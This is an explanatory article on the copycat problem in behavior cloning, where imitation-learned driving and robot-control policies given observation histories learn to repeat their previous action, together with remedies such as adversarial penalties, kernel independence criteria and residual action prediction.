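# Remedies for imitation policies that learn to repeat their previous action

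## How a policy learns to repeat its last action

Imitation learning builds a controller from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a person operating a robot arm by remote control. Its most widely used form is behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy (the function that turns a machine's observations into actions). For each recorded situation, the policy outputs an action, and training reduces the difference between that action and the expert's. The method dates from the 1960s, and engineers have since used it for cars, drones and robot arms. It needs only a file of demonstrations, with no reward signal and no trial and error in the world.

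One failure has recurred in imitation learning for two decades. A policy that receives a window of past observations can match the expert closely on recorded data but keep repeating its previous action once it acts for itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem. Such a policy has learned a copycat shortcut, which means it predicts the next action from the previous ones instead of from the current situation.

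### Why a policy needs past frames

Write the demonstrations as pairs $(o_t, a_t)$, the observation and the expert's action at time $t$. Behavior cloning typically looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest mean squared error over the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(\pi(o_t)-a_t\right)^2$$

The designer wants the policy to do well in rollouts, which are runs where it acts in the environment and faces the consequences of its own actions. Training does not use rollouts, so a low error is only indirect evidence that the policy will behave well.

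The case for past frames comes from partial observability. A single image from a car's front camera does not show how fast the vehicle ahead is moving, nor the pedestrian who has just passed behind a van. Many different states of the world produce the same image, and they may call for different actions. The usual answer is to give the policy an observation history, the current observation together with a window of earlier ones:

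$$\tilde{o}_t = [o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots, o_{t-H+1}]$$

This is a single-frame policy when $H=1$ and a history policy when $H>1$ with no further precaution. Even $H=2$ adds a lot of information, because the difference between two frames gives an estimate of velocity.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in imitation learning, the best-performing robot policies still typically see only the current observation, in large part because adding history so often makes a cloned policy worse. This is surprising because history gives the policy more information, and designers routinely add memory in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from its own trials.

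### The traffic light

Wen and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert in a 300-frame recording brakes for the first 200 frames and presses the throttle from frame 201 onward. A rule that ignores the light and repeats the expert's action from the previous frame is right on 299 of the 300 frames. It is wrong only on frame 201, assuming the car was already braking before the recording began. If the brake is coded as 0 and the throttle as 1, the rule's mean squared error is 1/300, or about 0.003.

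At frame 202, the rule outputs throttle only because the expert pressed the throttle at frame 201. In a rollout, there is no expert to do so. The car is stopped at the light with its brake on, so the rule copies the brake, and at the next frame the previous action is a brake again, this time the policy's own. The policy keeps braking after the light turns green, so the car never starts, even though the rule gets only one frame wrong on the recording.

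A policy that watches the light but misreads it on six of the 300 frames has an error of 6/300, six times that of the copying rule, yet in a rollout it would drive off within a frame or two of the change. Training on the recording therefore ranks the copying rule, which is useless, above this one. A perfect policy would beat both, but it would get only one more frame right than the copying rule. To get that frame right, the network has to pick out a small lamp in a large image, whereas the car's own motion is plain from any two successive frames. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows the same pattern in recordings from CARLA, a photorealistic driving simulator, and expresses the comparison between the two kinds of error as an inequality.

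Repeating the previous action can also keep a car moving when it should stop. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who comes into view while the car is moving. The expert brakes at once, but a policy that repeats its previous action brakes late or not at all.

### Two conditions for the shortcut

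Wen and colleagues expect the shortcut to appear when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

A driver who brakes for 200 frames in a row meets the first condition. The second is less obvious because the policy receives images and no list of past actions, but a history policy can infer $a_{t-1}$ from $o_t$ and $o_{t-1}$. Two identical frames indicate that the car is stationary, and therefore that the driver is braking, while a scene that expands from one frame to the next indicates that the car is under power. The policy can then output the inferred action as its prediction of $a_t$. If the expert's actions changed unpredictably, this prediction would be poor and training would drive the policy away from it. A policy that saw only one frame usually couldn't infer the previous action to copy it.

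A policy usually infers its past action from a window of earlier frames, but a speedometer reading or a stored copy of the last command also reveals it. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy in simulation on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight, with the last velocity command among its inputs. The policy's median error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions. To find out which inputs determined the output, Lee swapped one input at a time between frames. Swapping the last command changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. These results come from one simulator with one training run per recipe, but a swap test is better evidence of copying than a failed mission, since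 missions fail for many reasons.

### Why this is not overfitting

Wen and colleagues note that as a policy gains access to history, its fit to held-out demonstrations improves, but the reward it earns in the environment falls. Overfitting does not explain this result, because a policy that had fitted the peculiarities of its training demonstrations would also do worse on held-out ones from the same source.

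Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) give the clearest figures in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained driving policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and some of the policies saw the car's past positions drawn into an overhead view of the scene. Adding this history improved held-out perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the expert's actions, from 0.989 to 0.834. When the policies drove, however, the same change cut the average distance between interventions from 268.95 to 144.92 and raised collisions per 100 metres from 3.38 to 6.49. Collision counts varied a great deal between runs, but adding history again improved prediction and worsened driving when the researchers fixed the overhead view to face north, with perplexity falling from 0.969 to 0.853 and distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70.

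Held-out data don't reveal the fault because they come from the same expert as the training data. The expert's own past actions produced every held-out observation history, so copying works as well there as it did in training. In a rollout, the policy's actions produce the history instead. This is called distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in rollouts, and no amount of held-out expert driving will capture it. Choosing the version of a policy with the lowest held-out error, which is standard practice, can therefore select the copying policy where the shortcut is available.

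Wang and colleagues described their result as overfitting to the expert's data distribution, but Chuang and colleagues state that the copycat problem is not overfitting. They disagree partly about what the word means. A policy has not overfitted in the textbook sense if it matches everything the expert does, including in examples it was not trained on, and fails only outside that range. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because more recordings of the same kind are a natural fix for memorization but may do nothing to reduce copying.

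### Measuring the shortcut

Poor rollouts alone do not prove that a policy is copying its previous action, so Wen and colleagues devised a test of action predictability. They ran each policy, recorded its actions, and trained a two-layer network to predict $a_t$ from the previous nine actions, without observations. They then measured the network's mean squared error on runs it had not seen. A low error means that the policy's actions can be predicted accurately from its earlier ones. They compared each policy's error with the expert's because competent behavior is itself fairly smooth.

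They applied the test to six robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which bodies hop, walk, run or reach for a target. They had trained the experts by reinforcement learning with full information. The cloned policies received only joint positions, without velocities or external forces, and the history policy received two successive observations. In the table below, the ratio is the expert's prediction error divided by the history policy's, and the last three columns give average reward per episode.

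| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, history policy | Ratio | Reward, single-frame policy | Reward, history policy | Reward, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0691 | 0.0066 | 10.5 | 1300 | 1750 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 0.00860 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 4963 |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −10 |
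| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1336 |

On every task, the history policy was more predictable than the expert it imitated. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.00860 for the expert and 0.00107 for the history policy. This predictability also showed in the recorded behavior, where one Walker2d policy fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah policies never moved from their starting position.

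The measure has limits, because a robot that has fallen over and lies still is highly predictable whatever made it fall, and mean squared error also shrinks when a policy makes smaller movements. Wen and colleagues report that reward, as a share of the expert's, tends to fall as the logarithm of the ratio rises. The two extremes fit this pattern. The history policy earned 61% of the expert's reward on HalfCheetah, where the ratio is lowest, and 11% on Humanoid, where it is highest. Ant is a clear exception, with the second-highest ratio and the best relative reward, 75%. Results from six tasks of very different difficulty can support little more than a tendency.

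The reward columns show that history raised the average on five of the six tasks, though in Hopper the gain was well within the spread between training runs. The common claim that history makes imitation policies worse is therefore too simple, since it did not do so overall here. The effect of the shortcut appears in the remaining gap between the history policy's reward and the expert's. A designer who compared the history policy only with the single-frame policy would have seen no problem on most of these tasks.

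Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) later used a slightly different form of the test in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They predicted each action from only the previous action and reported the ratio without the logarithm. A value above 1 indicates copying, and a value below 1 indicates that the policy's actions depend on one another less than the expert's do.

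### Early reports of the problem

LeCun, Muller and colleagues (2005) published the reasoning behind the two conditions 15 years before the copycat problem was named. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, they trained a 50-centimetre truck to steer around obstacles, using 95,000 pairs of left and right camera images with a human driver's steering angles. They decided not to give the network several successive frames, although these would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect. Because steering is smooth, the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle, and a network can infer that rate from successive frames. It would then keep the truck turning at the same rate, and "the robot would simply turn in circles." They offered this as an argument and reported no results for a policy with several frames.

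de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, recast the matter as a question about causes. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which gives a low error on the recordings and is no help on the road. If the designer masks the dashboard, the policy has to rely on the pedestrian ahead. The light is an effect of braking, but passive recordings give the learner no way to tell it from a cause. To test the idea, they added the expert's previous action to the input of five standard tasks, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen of an Atari game. All their policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never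 earned it. In the game Pong they had the lower held-out loss and the lower reward.

That experiment isolates the effect, but it gives the policy its past action directly. It doesn't show how often a policy will extract that action from ordinary observations, which the MuJoCo measurements later addressed. In the same year, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) reported a less artificial case in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They gave a driving policy one image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the policy came to associate low speed with no throttle. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. They called this the inertia problem, and counted a test drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds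 before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, which is the opposite of what memorizing too few examples would normally produce.

### Rival diagnoses

Researchers agree far more about the symptom than about its cause, so their remedies differ. De Haan and colleagues argue that behavior cloning ignores causal structure and so cannot separate the reasons for an expert's action from things that merely accompany it. Chuang and colleagues blame the network, because nothing in it stops information about the previous action from reaching the output. Wen and colleagues (2021) blame imbalanced data. Changepoints, the recorded moments when the expert's earlier actions do not predict the next one, are too rare to affect the training loss much. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the distribution shift to feedback, since a policy's actions determine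 what it observes next. This explanation suggests using expert queries, in which the expert labels situations the policy itself has reached. Mark and colleagues argue that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so any set of demonstrations covers very few of them. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues suspect overfitting, at least when a diffusion policy is trained on few demonstrations. Diffusion policies produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random action sequence. Torne and colleagues argue that these policies rely too little on past actions, whereas older policies rely on them too much.

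## Removing past-action information from the policy's representation

One family of remedies removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation. This representation is a list of numbers that a neural policy computes from its observation history, and the policy computes its action from those numbers alone. If they contain no information about the previous action, the policy cannot copy it, however well copying would score on the recordings. Because the designer already knows that the previous action is the variable causing the problem, this approach doesn't require new data, expert queries or a map of every cause in the task.

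A designer can cover the dashboard light in De Haan and colleagues' example, but the previous action is not confined to one part of the image. Deleting the earlier frames would also remove information about how the other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues (2020) therefore kept the frames and trained the network to discard information about the previous action.

### An adversary that looks for the previous action

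One method splits the policy into two networks. An encoder $E$ turns the observation history into an embedding $e_t = E(\tilde{o}_t)$, and a decoder $F$ turns the embedding into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, learns to predict the expert's previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the embedding. The encoder is trained to make the adversary fail. If a network trained only to recover $a_{t-1}$ from the embedding cannot do so, the decoder probably cannot either.

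The simplest version of this would also remove most of the embedding's information about $a_t$, because the expert's successive actions are so similar. Wen and colleagues solved this with a target-conditioned adversary, which receives the expert's current action as a second input. The adversary can already predict from $a_t$ whatever the two actions have in common, so the encoder's objective improves only when it removes information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not provide. Formally, the encoder maximizes the conditional entropy $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$, the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the embedding and the current action are known.

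The invented traffic-light recording, with 200 frames of braking (0) and then 100 of throttle (1), illustrates the difference. The encoder and decoder minimize the policy's mean squared error minus twice the adversary's, with the factor of two taken from Wen and colleagues. The table gives this value for three possible embeddings, assuming the adversary always makes the best possible guess.

| What the embedding contains | Policy's error | Total if the adversary sees only the embedding | Total if it also sees the current action |
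|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.222 | −0.220 | 0.216 |
| The previous action | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| The correct current action | 0 | −0.007 | −0.007 |

An empty embedding has the lowest total loss when the adversary receives only the embedding, but it would make the policy press the throttle a third of the way at every frame. If the adversary also receives the current action, the correct embedding has the lowest total loss and the empty one has the highest.

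By the same arithmetic, the penalty is mild. Copying's total is now 0.010 higher than the correct embedding's, a gap equivalent to three wrong frames instead of one. A policy that uses the light but misreads it on six frames would have a total of about 0.013, so training would still favor copying. The adversary's weight would have to exceed about 5 to reverse that order.

### What the information bottleneck adds

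The adversary targets a single variable, but an observation history may contain other misleading information. Wen and colleagues therefore added an information bottleneck, a training penalty on how much information the embedding carries about the input. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a spread $\sigma_t$ for each number in the embedding, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting normal distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal one. To pass on a detail reliably, the encoder must move the mean away from zero or reduce the spread. Either change raises the penalty, so the encoder keeps a detail only if the improvement in prediction outweighs the added penalty.

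The full objective combines the three parts:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared error. The first term is ordinary behavior cloning, the second is the bottleneck, and the third is the adversary's error with a minus sign. The adversary maximizes the expression by reducing its error, while the encoder minimizes it by increasing that error. The weights were $\alpha = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ on every task.

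Adversarial training can be unstable. Wen and colleagues found it helpful to give the networks different learning rates and to add noise to the embedding while training the adversary. They also first trained the encoder against the adversary, then used it to initialize a second network with the bottleneck, which they trained on prediction error and the KL penalty alone.

### Results on six control tasks

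Wen and colleagues tested the method on the six MuJoCo tasks they had used to measure copying. They trained five policies per method on 1,000 to 200,000 recorded steps, depending on the task. The table gives average reward per episode for the history policy, the full method and three partial versions.

| Task | History policy | Bottleneck only | Adversary only | Both, but adversary not shown current action | Full method | Expert |
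|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 2030 | 1970 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 683 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 696 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −57 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 929 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1260 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |

The full method beat the history policy on all six tasks. It closed 83% of the gap to the expert on HalfCheetah and 53% on Hopper, but only 2% on Humanoid, where reward rose from 565 to 671 and the expert scored 4963. If copying were the main obstacle on Humanoid, suppressing it should have helped more, so something else must limit the policy there.

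Results from the partial versions support showing the adversary the current action. Without that input, reward fell from 1086 to 322 on Hopper and from 1250 to 795 on HalfCheetah, about the same as the history policy's reward on each. There was no similar drop on Walker2d or Reacher.

The evidence for the adversary itself is weaker. On HalfCheetah the bottleneck alone earned 1260, slightly more than the full method, and on Ant it supplied 280 of the 400 points gained. A general penalty on information, which does not target past actions, therefore produced much of the improvement on some tasks. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper by Wen and colleagues, had called the bottleneck ad hoc and separate from the paper's main claim. The results are consistent with leaked past actions causing the harm, but on HalfCheetah and Ant they fit almost as well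 with the broader explanation that the history policy uses too much of its input. Hopper is the clearest exception, because the adversary helped more than the bottleneck there and the combination helped far more than either alone.

### How much past-action information remained

Reward alone cannot show that the method worked for the intended reason, so Wen and colleagues trained a fresh network, on Hopper, to predict the previous action from the embedding and the current action. The network's mean squared error was 0.00038 with the history policy's embedding and 0.00597 with the embedding trained against the adversary. A network given only the current action had an error of 0.00500, so the adversarially trained embedding added essentially no usable information about the previous action. This is good evidence that the adversary had the intended effect, though the test covered one task and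 used a small network, and a larger network might have recovered more.

In rollouts, the policy's actions also became harder to predict from its earlier ones on every task. On Hopper, the prediction error roughly doubled, from 0.00107 to 0.00226, still far below the expert's 0.00860. On Walker2d, it rose to 0.0307, above the expert's 0.0247. A policy that is less predictable than the expert may be responding well to its surroundings, or it may just be jittery.

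On all six tasks, the full method predicted held-out expert actions less accurately than the history policy but earned more reward, so a designer who chose between them by held-out error would always pick the policy that earned less reward. On Hopper, the version with the adversary and no bottleneck had a held-out prediction error of 0.00948, about ten times the history policy's 0.00089, yet it earned a reward of 683 to the history policy's 293. The exact ratio of errors is unreliable, because the same paper's appendix reports Hopper errors of 0.0049 for the history policy and 0.0087 for the full method.

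A second NeurIPS reviewer of Wen and colleagues offered a different explanation for the predictable behavior that had motivated the method. When similar observations come with conflicting actions, a cloned policy tends to average them, and the averaged actions are smoother than the originals even if the policy copies nothing. The reviewer accepted Wen and colleagues' reply, and the Hopper test also counts against averaging as the full explanation, since averaging would not be expected to make an embedding encode the previous action so precisely. But the decoder may ignore that information, so the test does not show how much copying took place.

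### Replacing the adversary with a formula

Three years later, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, kept the diagnosis and replaced the machinery. They began by defining the fault. If $\hat{a}_t$ is the policy's action and $a_t$ the expert's, then no harmful information leaks when

$$\hat{a}_t \perp a_{t-1} \mid a_t$$

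The condition means that, given the expert's current action, the expert's previous action $a_{t-1}$ provides no further information about the policy's action. The policy's action may still resemble $a_{t-1}$ to the extent that the correct action does. A policy that repeats $a_{t-1}$ at a changepoint violates the condition.

They then proved that it is enough to impose this condition on the representation. The policy computes its action from $e_t$ alone, so the action cannot contain more information about $a_{t-1}$ than $e_t$ does. In terms of conditional mutual information, which measures how much two variables reveal about each other when a third is known,

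$$I(\hat{a}_t; a_{t-1} \mid a_t) \le I(e_t; a_{t-1} \mid a_t)$$

If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left. Training therefore minimizes the behavior cloning loss plus $\alpha$ times a measure of the dependence between $e_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ given $a_t$.

The target-conditioned adversary is one such measure. The conditional mutual information equals $H(a_{t-1} \mid a_t) - H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$. The first term depends only on the recordings, so minimizing the difference means maximizing the second term, which the adversary estimates. Seo and colleagues object that this estimate can understate the leak, though never overstate it, because the adversary may fail to find leaked information. The adversary also requires an additional network, which must keep improving during training as the encoder changes. Using a squared-error loss amounts to assuming that the adversary's errors are normally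 distributed.

Their replacement is the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, which they compute directly from a batch of recorded frames. The criterion uses kernels, functions that score how similar two data points are. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between points grows. The calculation has three steps.

1. For a batch of $n$ frames, compute three $n \times n$ tables of similarities between every pair: $K_e$ for the embeddings, $K_p$ for the expert's previous actions and $K_c$ for the expert's current actions.
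2. For each frame $i$, use ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty that keeps the solution stable) to find weights $w_i = (K_c + n\lambda I)^{-1}k_i$, where $k_i$ is the $i$-th column of $K_c$ and $\lambda$ is here the size of the ridge penalty. The weights concentrate on frames where the expert took nearly the same current action.
3. Using those weights, compute the score below and average it over the batch, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

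$$w_i^\top (K_e \odot K_p)\, w_i \;-\; 2\, w_i^\top (K_e w_i \odot K_p w_i) \;+\; (w_i^\top K_e w_i)(w_i^\top K_p w_i)$$

The score compares frames where the expert took the same action. If frames with similar embeddings also tend to have similar previous actions, the embedding leaks information about the previous action and the score is high. With a suitable kernel, the quantity that the score estimates is zero only when there is no leak. Because the score is an explicit formula, gradient descent can reduce it without a second network or adversarial training.

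### What the kernel penalty achieved

Seo and colleagues tested the penalty on four MuJoCo tasks, with histories of two and four observations and 30,000 recorded steps from D4RL, a public collection of demonstrations. The scores below are averages over five training runs, normalized to a scale of 0 to 100. The third method uses a different neural network to estimate how much past-action information the representation contains.

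| Task and history length | History policy | Adversary of Wen and colleagues | Neural estimate of mutual information | Kernel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| Hopper, 4 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 58.6 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d, 4 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 68.7 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 79.1 |
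| Ant, 2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| Ant, 4 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 64.6 |

The kernel penalty had the highest average in every row, though its lead over the history policy on Ant was small. In a simulated lane-following task in CARLA, it raised the score from 52.5 to 72.9. It also raised the average score of a Decision Transformer, a larger sequence-modeling network, on Hopper (20.7 to 26.1) and Walker2d (23.9 to 32.6), though the error ranges overlap on both tasks. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on driving planners, still lists the penalty among the available remedies.

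The earlier method did worse in the table than in its original experiments. The adversary had nearly quadrupled reward on Hopper in those experiments, but here it made no difference with two observations and lost almost 11 points with four. A bottleneck alone, which had done well in 2020, raised the average in only three of the eight settings at each of the two strengths that Seo and colleagues tried. The demonstrations, networks and amounts of data all differed between the two papers, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, the adversary's gains depend so much on the setup that they give little reason to expect it to work on a new task.

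It is also unclear why the kernel penalty works. Seo and colleagues measured how much past-action information leaked into the trained policies' actions, and the leak had hardly changed. On Walker2d with two observations, where the score rose by 27 points, the kernel measure fell from 0.0544 to 0.0536, or 1.5%, while an estimate of conditional mutual information rose slightly, from 0.269 to 0.271. On Ant with two observations, that second estimate fell by 13%, the largest drop among the eight settings, but the score gained only 3 points. The kernel measure can stay above zero in a finite sample even when nothing leaks, so a small percentage drop may matter more than it appears to. But because one measure fell and the other rose on Walker2d, they cannot establish that reducing the leak produced the gain.

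Their other evidence for the mechanism is a correlation of −0.81 between leakage and score across plain history policies, and of −0.82 to −0.93 within single tasks. They obtained policies of varying quality by training on between 1,000 and 100,000 steps of data. More data would improve a policy for many reasons, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of reduced copying. The correlation also conflicts with Codevilla and colleagues' finding that inertia failures in driving became more common as data increased.

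The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. In a test on Walker2d, a larger weight always reduced the leak, but the weight with the smallest leak did not give the best score. Seo and colleagues tried five weights for each method and kept the one that scored best in rollouts, so choosing the weight required running the policies, even though training used only recordings. The plain history policy has no such weight, so its single result is compared with the best of five for each tuned method. They acknowledge that every method they tuned was sensitive to the weight, and that nobody yet knows how to set it from recorded data alone.

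### When the previous action carries something useful

This approach may remove information the policy needs, most clearly velocity. Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that hiding a simulated car's speed cut the success rate of a single-frame policy from 43% to 9%, and concluded that the car's own velocity accounts for most of the useful information in the history. Velocity is also the best clue to the previous action. If a car is moving fast as the driver starts to brake, the driver was probably using the throttle a moment earlier. An embedding that contains the speed therefore reveals the earlier throttle, which can't be inferred from the current brake command. The penalty discourages the encoder from keeping the speed just when the speed determines how hard to brake.

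The penalty applies to the embedding, and the encoder still receives every frame. In principle, the encoder can estimate the speed, compute how hard to brake and pass on only the result. An embedding that held only the correct action would leak no past-action information and still give the decoder everything it needs. In practice, encoders leave part of this computation to the decoder, which then lacks the speed.

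The experiments partly support both sides. On Hopper, showing the adversary the current action reduced the held-out error from 0.01462 to 0.00948, so the conditioning protected useful information, as Wen and colleagues intended. The history policy's error is far lower, at 0.00089, but much of that accuracy may come from copying, and held-out error cannot distinguish the loss of that shortcut from the loss of information the policy needed.

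A result from Chuang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Their driving policy combines the current image with features from a separate memory network that sees the history. In one variant, they trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which is the opposite of removing that information. This variant averaged 47.0 successful drives in dense traffic, compared with 34.1 for the plain history policy and 52.0 for the variant with their recommended training target. The separate path for the current image probably explains much of the gain, so the result doesn't prove that past-action information helped. It does show that a representation rich in this information need not make a policy worse.

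Chuang and colleagues also measured how well a small network could recover the previous action from several policies' features. The error was 0.0504 for a policy trained with extra weight on changepoints and 0.0483 for the history policy, so about the same information was available for copying. But when they replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, which makes a moving car appear stationary, the reweighted policy wrongly stopped in 23% of cases and the history policy in 41%. Since the reweighted policy copied less with similar information, how the decoder uses the previous action seems to matter at least as much as whether the representation contains it.

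More recent work on related problems faces the same tension. *CLAW* (2026) learns a compact code for the action that links one video frame to the next, and uses an adversarial penalty to discourage codes that reveal the next frame by themselves. The paper notes that if a robot's commands specify absolute joint positions, the command largely determines where the arm will be, so the penalty could also remove information about the action from the code. The experiments showed no sign of this, but they did not include a case in which the agent controls the whole scene. *ActMem-VLA* (2026), on robot policies that follow language instructions, treats past actions as a compact and useful memory. It argues that they help when a single observation is not enough, and cites as evidence a policy whose memory learns to reconstruct its past actions.

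### From joint positions to images

Nearly all the favourable results for these penalties come from low-dimensional inputs, in which a few dozen numbers describe a simulated body. Wen and colleagues write that the improvement in their image-based experiments "is not significant yet" and that the problem remains open for control from images. One of their reviewers made the same point about their test of Walker2d from pixels, and added that they had not trained the policy end to end from the images. The reviewer also considered the main tasks artificial because the experimenters had made them partially observable by deleting velocities. In later tests on images and in driving, the adversary produced small gains at best, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of adversarial training on such large and complex inputs.

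The kernel penalty avoids adversarial training, but there is little evidence that it works on images. For the lane-following task, Seo and colleagues used a pretrained image network with fixed parameters, so the penalty acted only on the layers above it. In a second driving task, set in a town, no method they tried did meaningfully better than random actions, probably because about 60% of the recorded pairs matched the same observation with different actions. They leave more realistic observations, including images and noisy inputs, to future work. They also assume that the history contains everything the expert relied on, and removing information from the representation cannot supply anything the history lacks.

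## Predicting the change in action instead of the action

The adversarial penalty has helped little with policies that use camera images. Chuang and colleagues, who attribute copying to the network's structure, designed their remedy for images. They split the network in two so that earlier frames can influence the action only through a feature meant to be of little use for copying.

### Two streams with a one-way connection

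The first half, the memory stream, receives the observation history, which in their driving experiments is the current frame and six earlier ones. It learns to predict the action residual, the difference between the expert's current action and the previous one:

$$r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

The second half, the policy stream, receives $m_t$, a list of numbers from the middle of the memory stream. Its only image is the current frame, which seldom reveals the previous action. It learns to predict the action $a_t$ rather than the residual. During a rollout, the policy stream's output controls the car, and the predicted residual is not used.

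A stop-gradient separates the two streams. Neural networks learn by sending corrections backward from the error to every layer that contributed to it. The stop-gradient lets $m_t$ pass forward into the policy stream but blocks the corrections that would come back. Without it, the policy stream's error would also train the memory stream, which would learn to supply the previous action because that information lowers the error.

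In the invented traffic-light recording, the expert brakes (0) for 200 frames and then presses the throttle (1) for 100, so the residual is 1 at frame 201 and 0 everywhere else. A memory stream that always predicts "no change" has a mean squared error of 1/300, the same as the copying rule. The two errors match on any recording because $(r_t - 0)^2$ and $(a_t - a_{t-1})^2$ are the same quantity. The new target therefore leaves the easy solution as rewarding as before but makes it less harmful. A history policy that learns the easy solution repeats its last action, whereas a memory stream that learns it doesn't have to encode anything, and the policy stream then drives from the current frame. At worst, the design should behave like a single-frame policy.

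*AD-WM* (2026) makes a similar point about models that predict how a scene will look after a robot acts. It notes that predicting a change and predicting the full value have the same optimum if the network can represent any function, so the choice affects only what a real network tends to learn. *ResWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts future visual features alongside its actions. In its experiments, predicting the change in those features worked substantially better than predicting the features themselves. Both papers concern images, not past actions, so they support the residual target only indirectly.

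### The bound behind the residual

Chuang and colleagues derive the residual target from the goal of maximizing $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$, the information that the memory feature adds about the current action when the previous action is already known. A feature that merely repeats $a_{t-1}$ scores zero. Because this quantity is hard to compute and unstable to optimize, they maximize a lower bound derived in three steps.

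1. Given $a_{t-1}$, the action and the residual determine each other, so information about one is information about the other: $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = I(m_t; r_t \mid a_{t-1})$.
2. By the definition of conditional mutual information, the right-hand side equals $H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1})$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty.
3. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so $H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \le H(r_t \mid m_t)$. Substituting the larger term gives the bound:

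$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by lowering the second term. Ordinary supervised training on $r_t$ does this by making the residual easier to predict from $m_t$.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not guarantee that $m_t$ loses its information about the previous action. They argue that training does not reward the memory stream for keeping that information, and that a network with limited capacity will use the space for something more useful. This argument holds for the original goal, which treats $a_{t-1}$ as already known, but not for the bound, where storing the previous action lowers $H(r_t \mid m_t)$ whenever that action helps to predict the change.

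The previous action usually does help predict the residual. In the traffic-light example, a change of +1 is possible only if the car was braking, so when the light is green, the network must infer whether the car was braking a moment ago to distinguish a change from no change. To predict the residual well, the memory stream must therefore infer the previous action at some stage, and $m_t$ comes from a middle stage.

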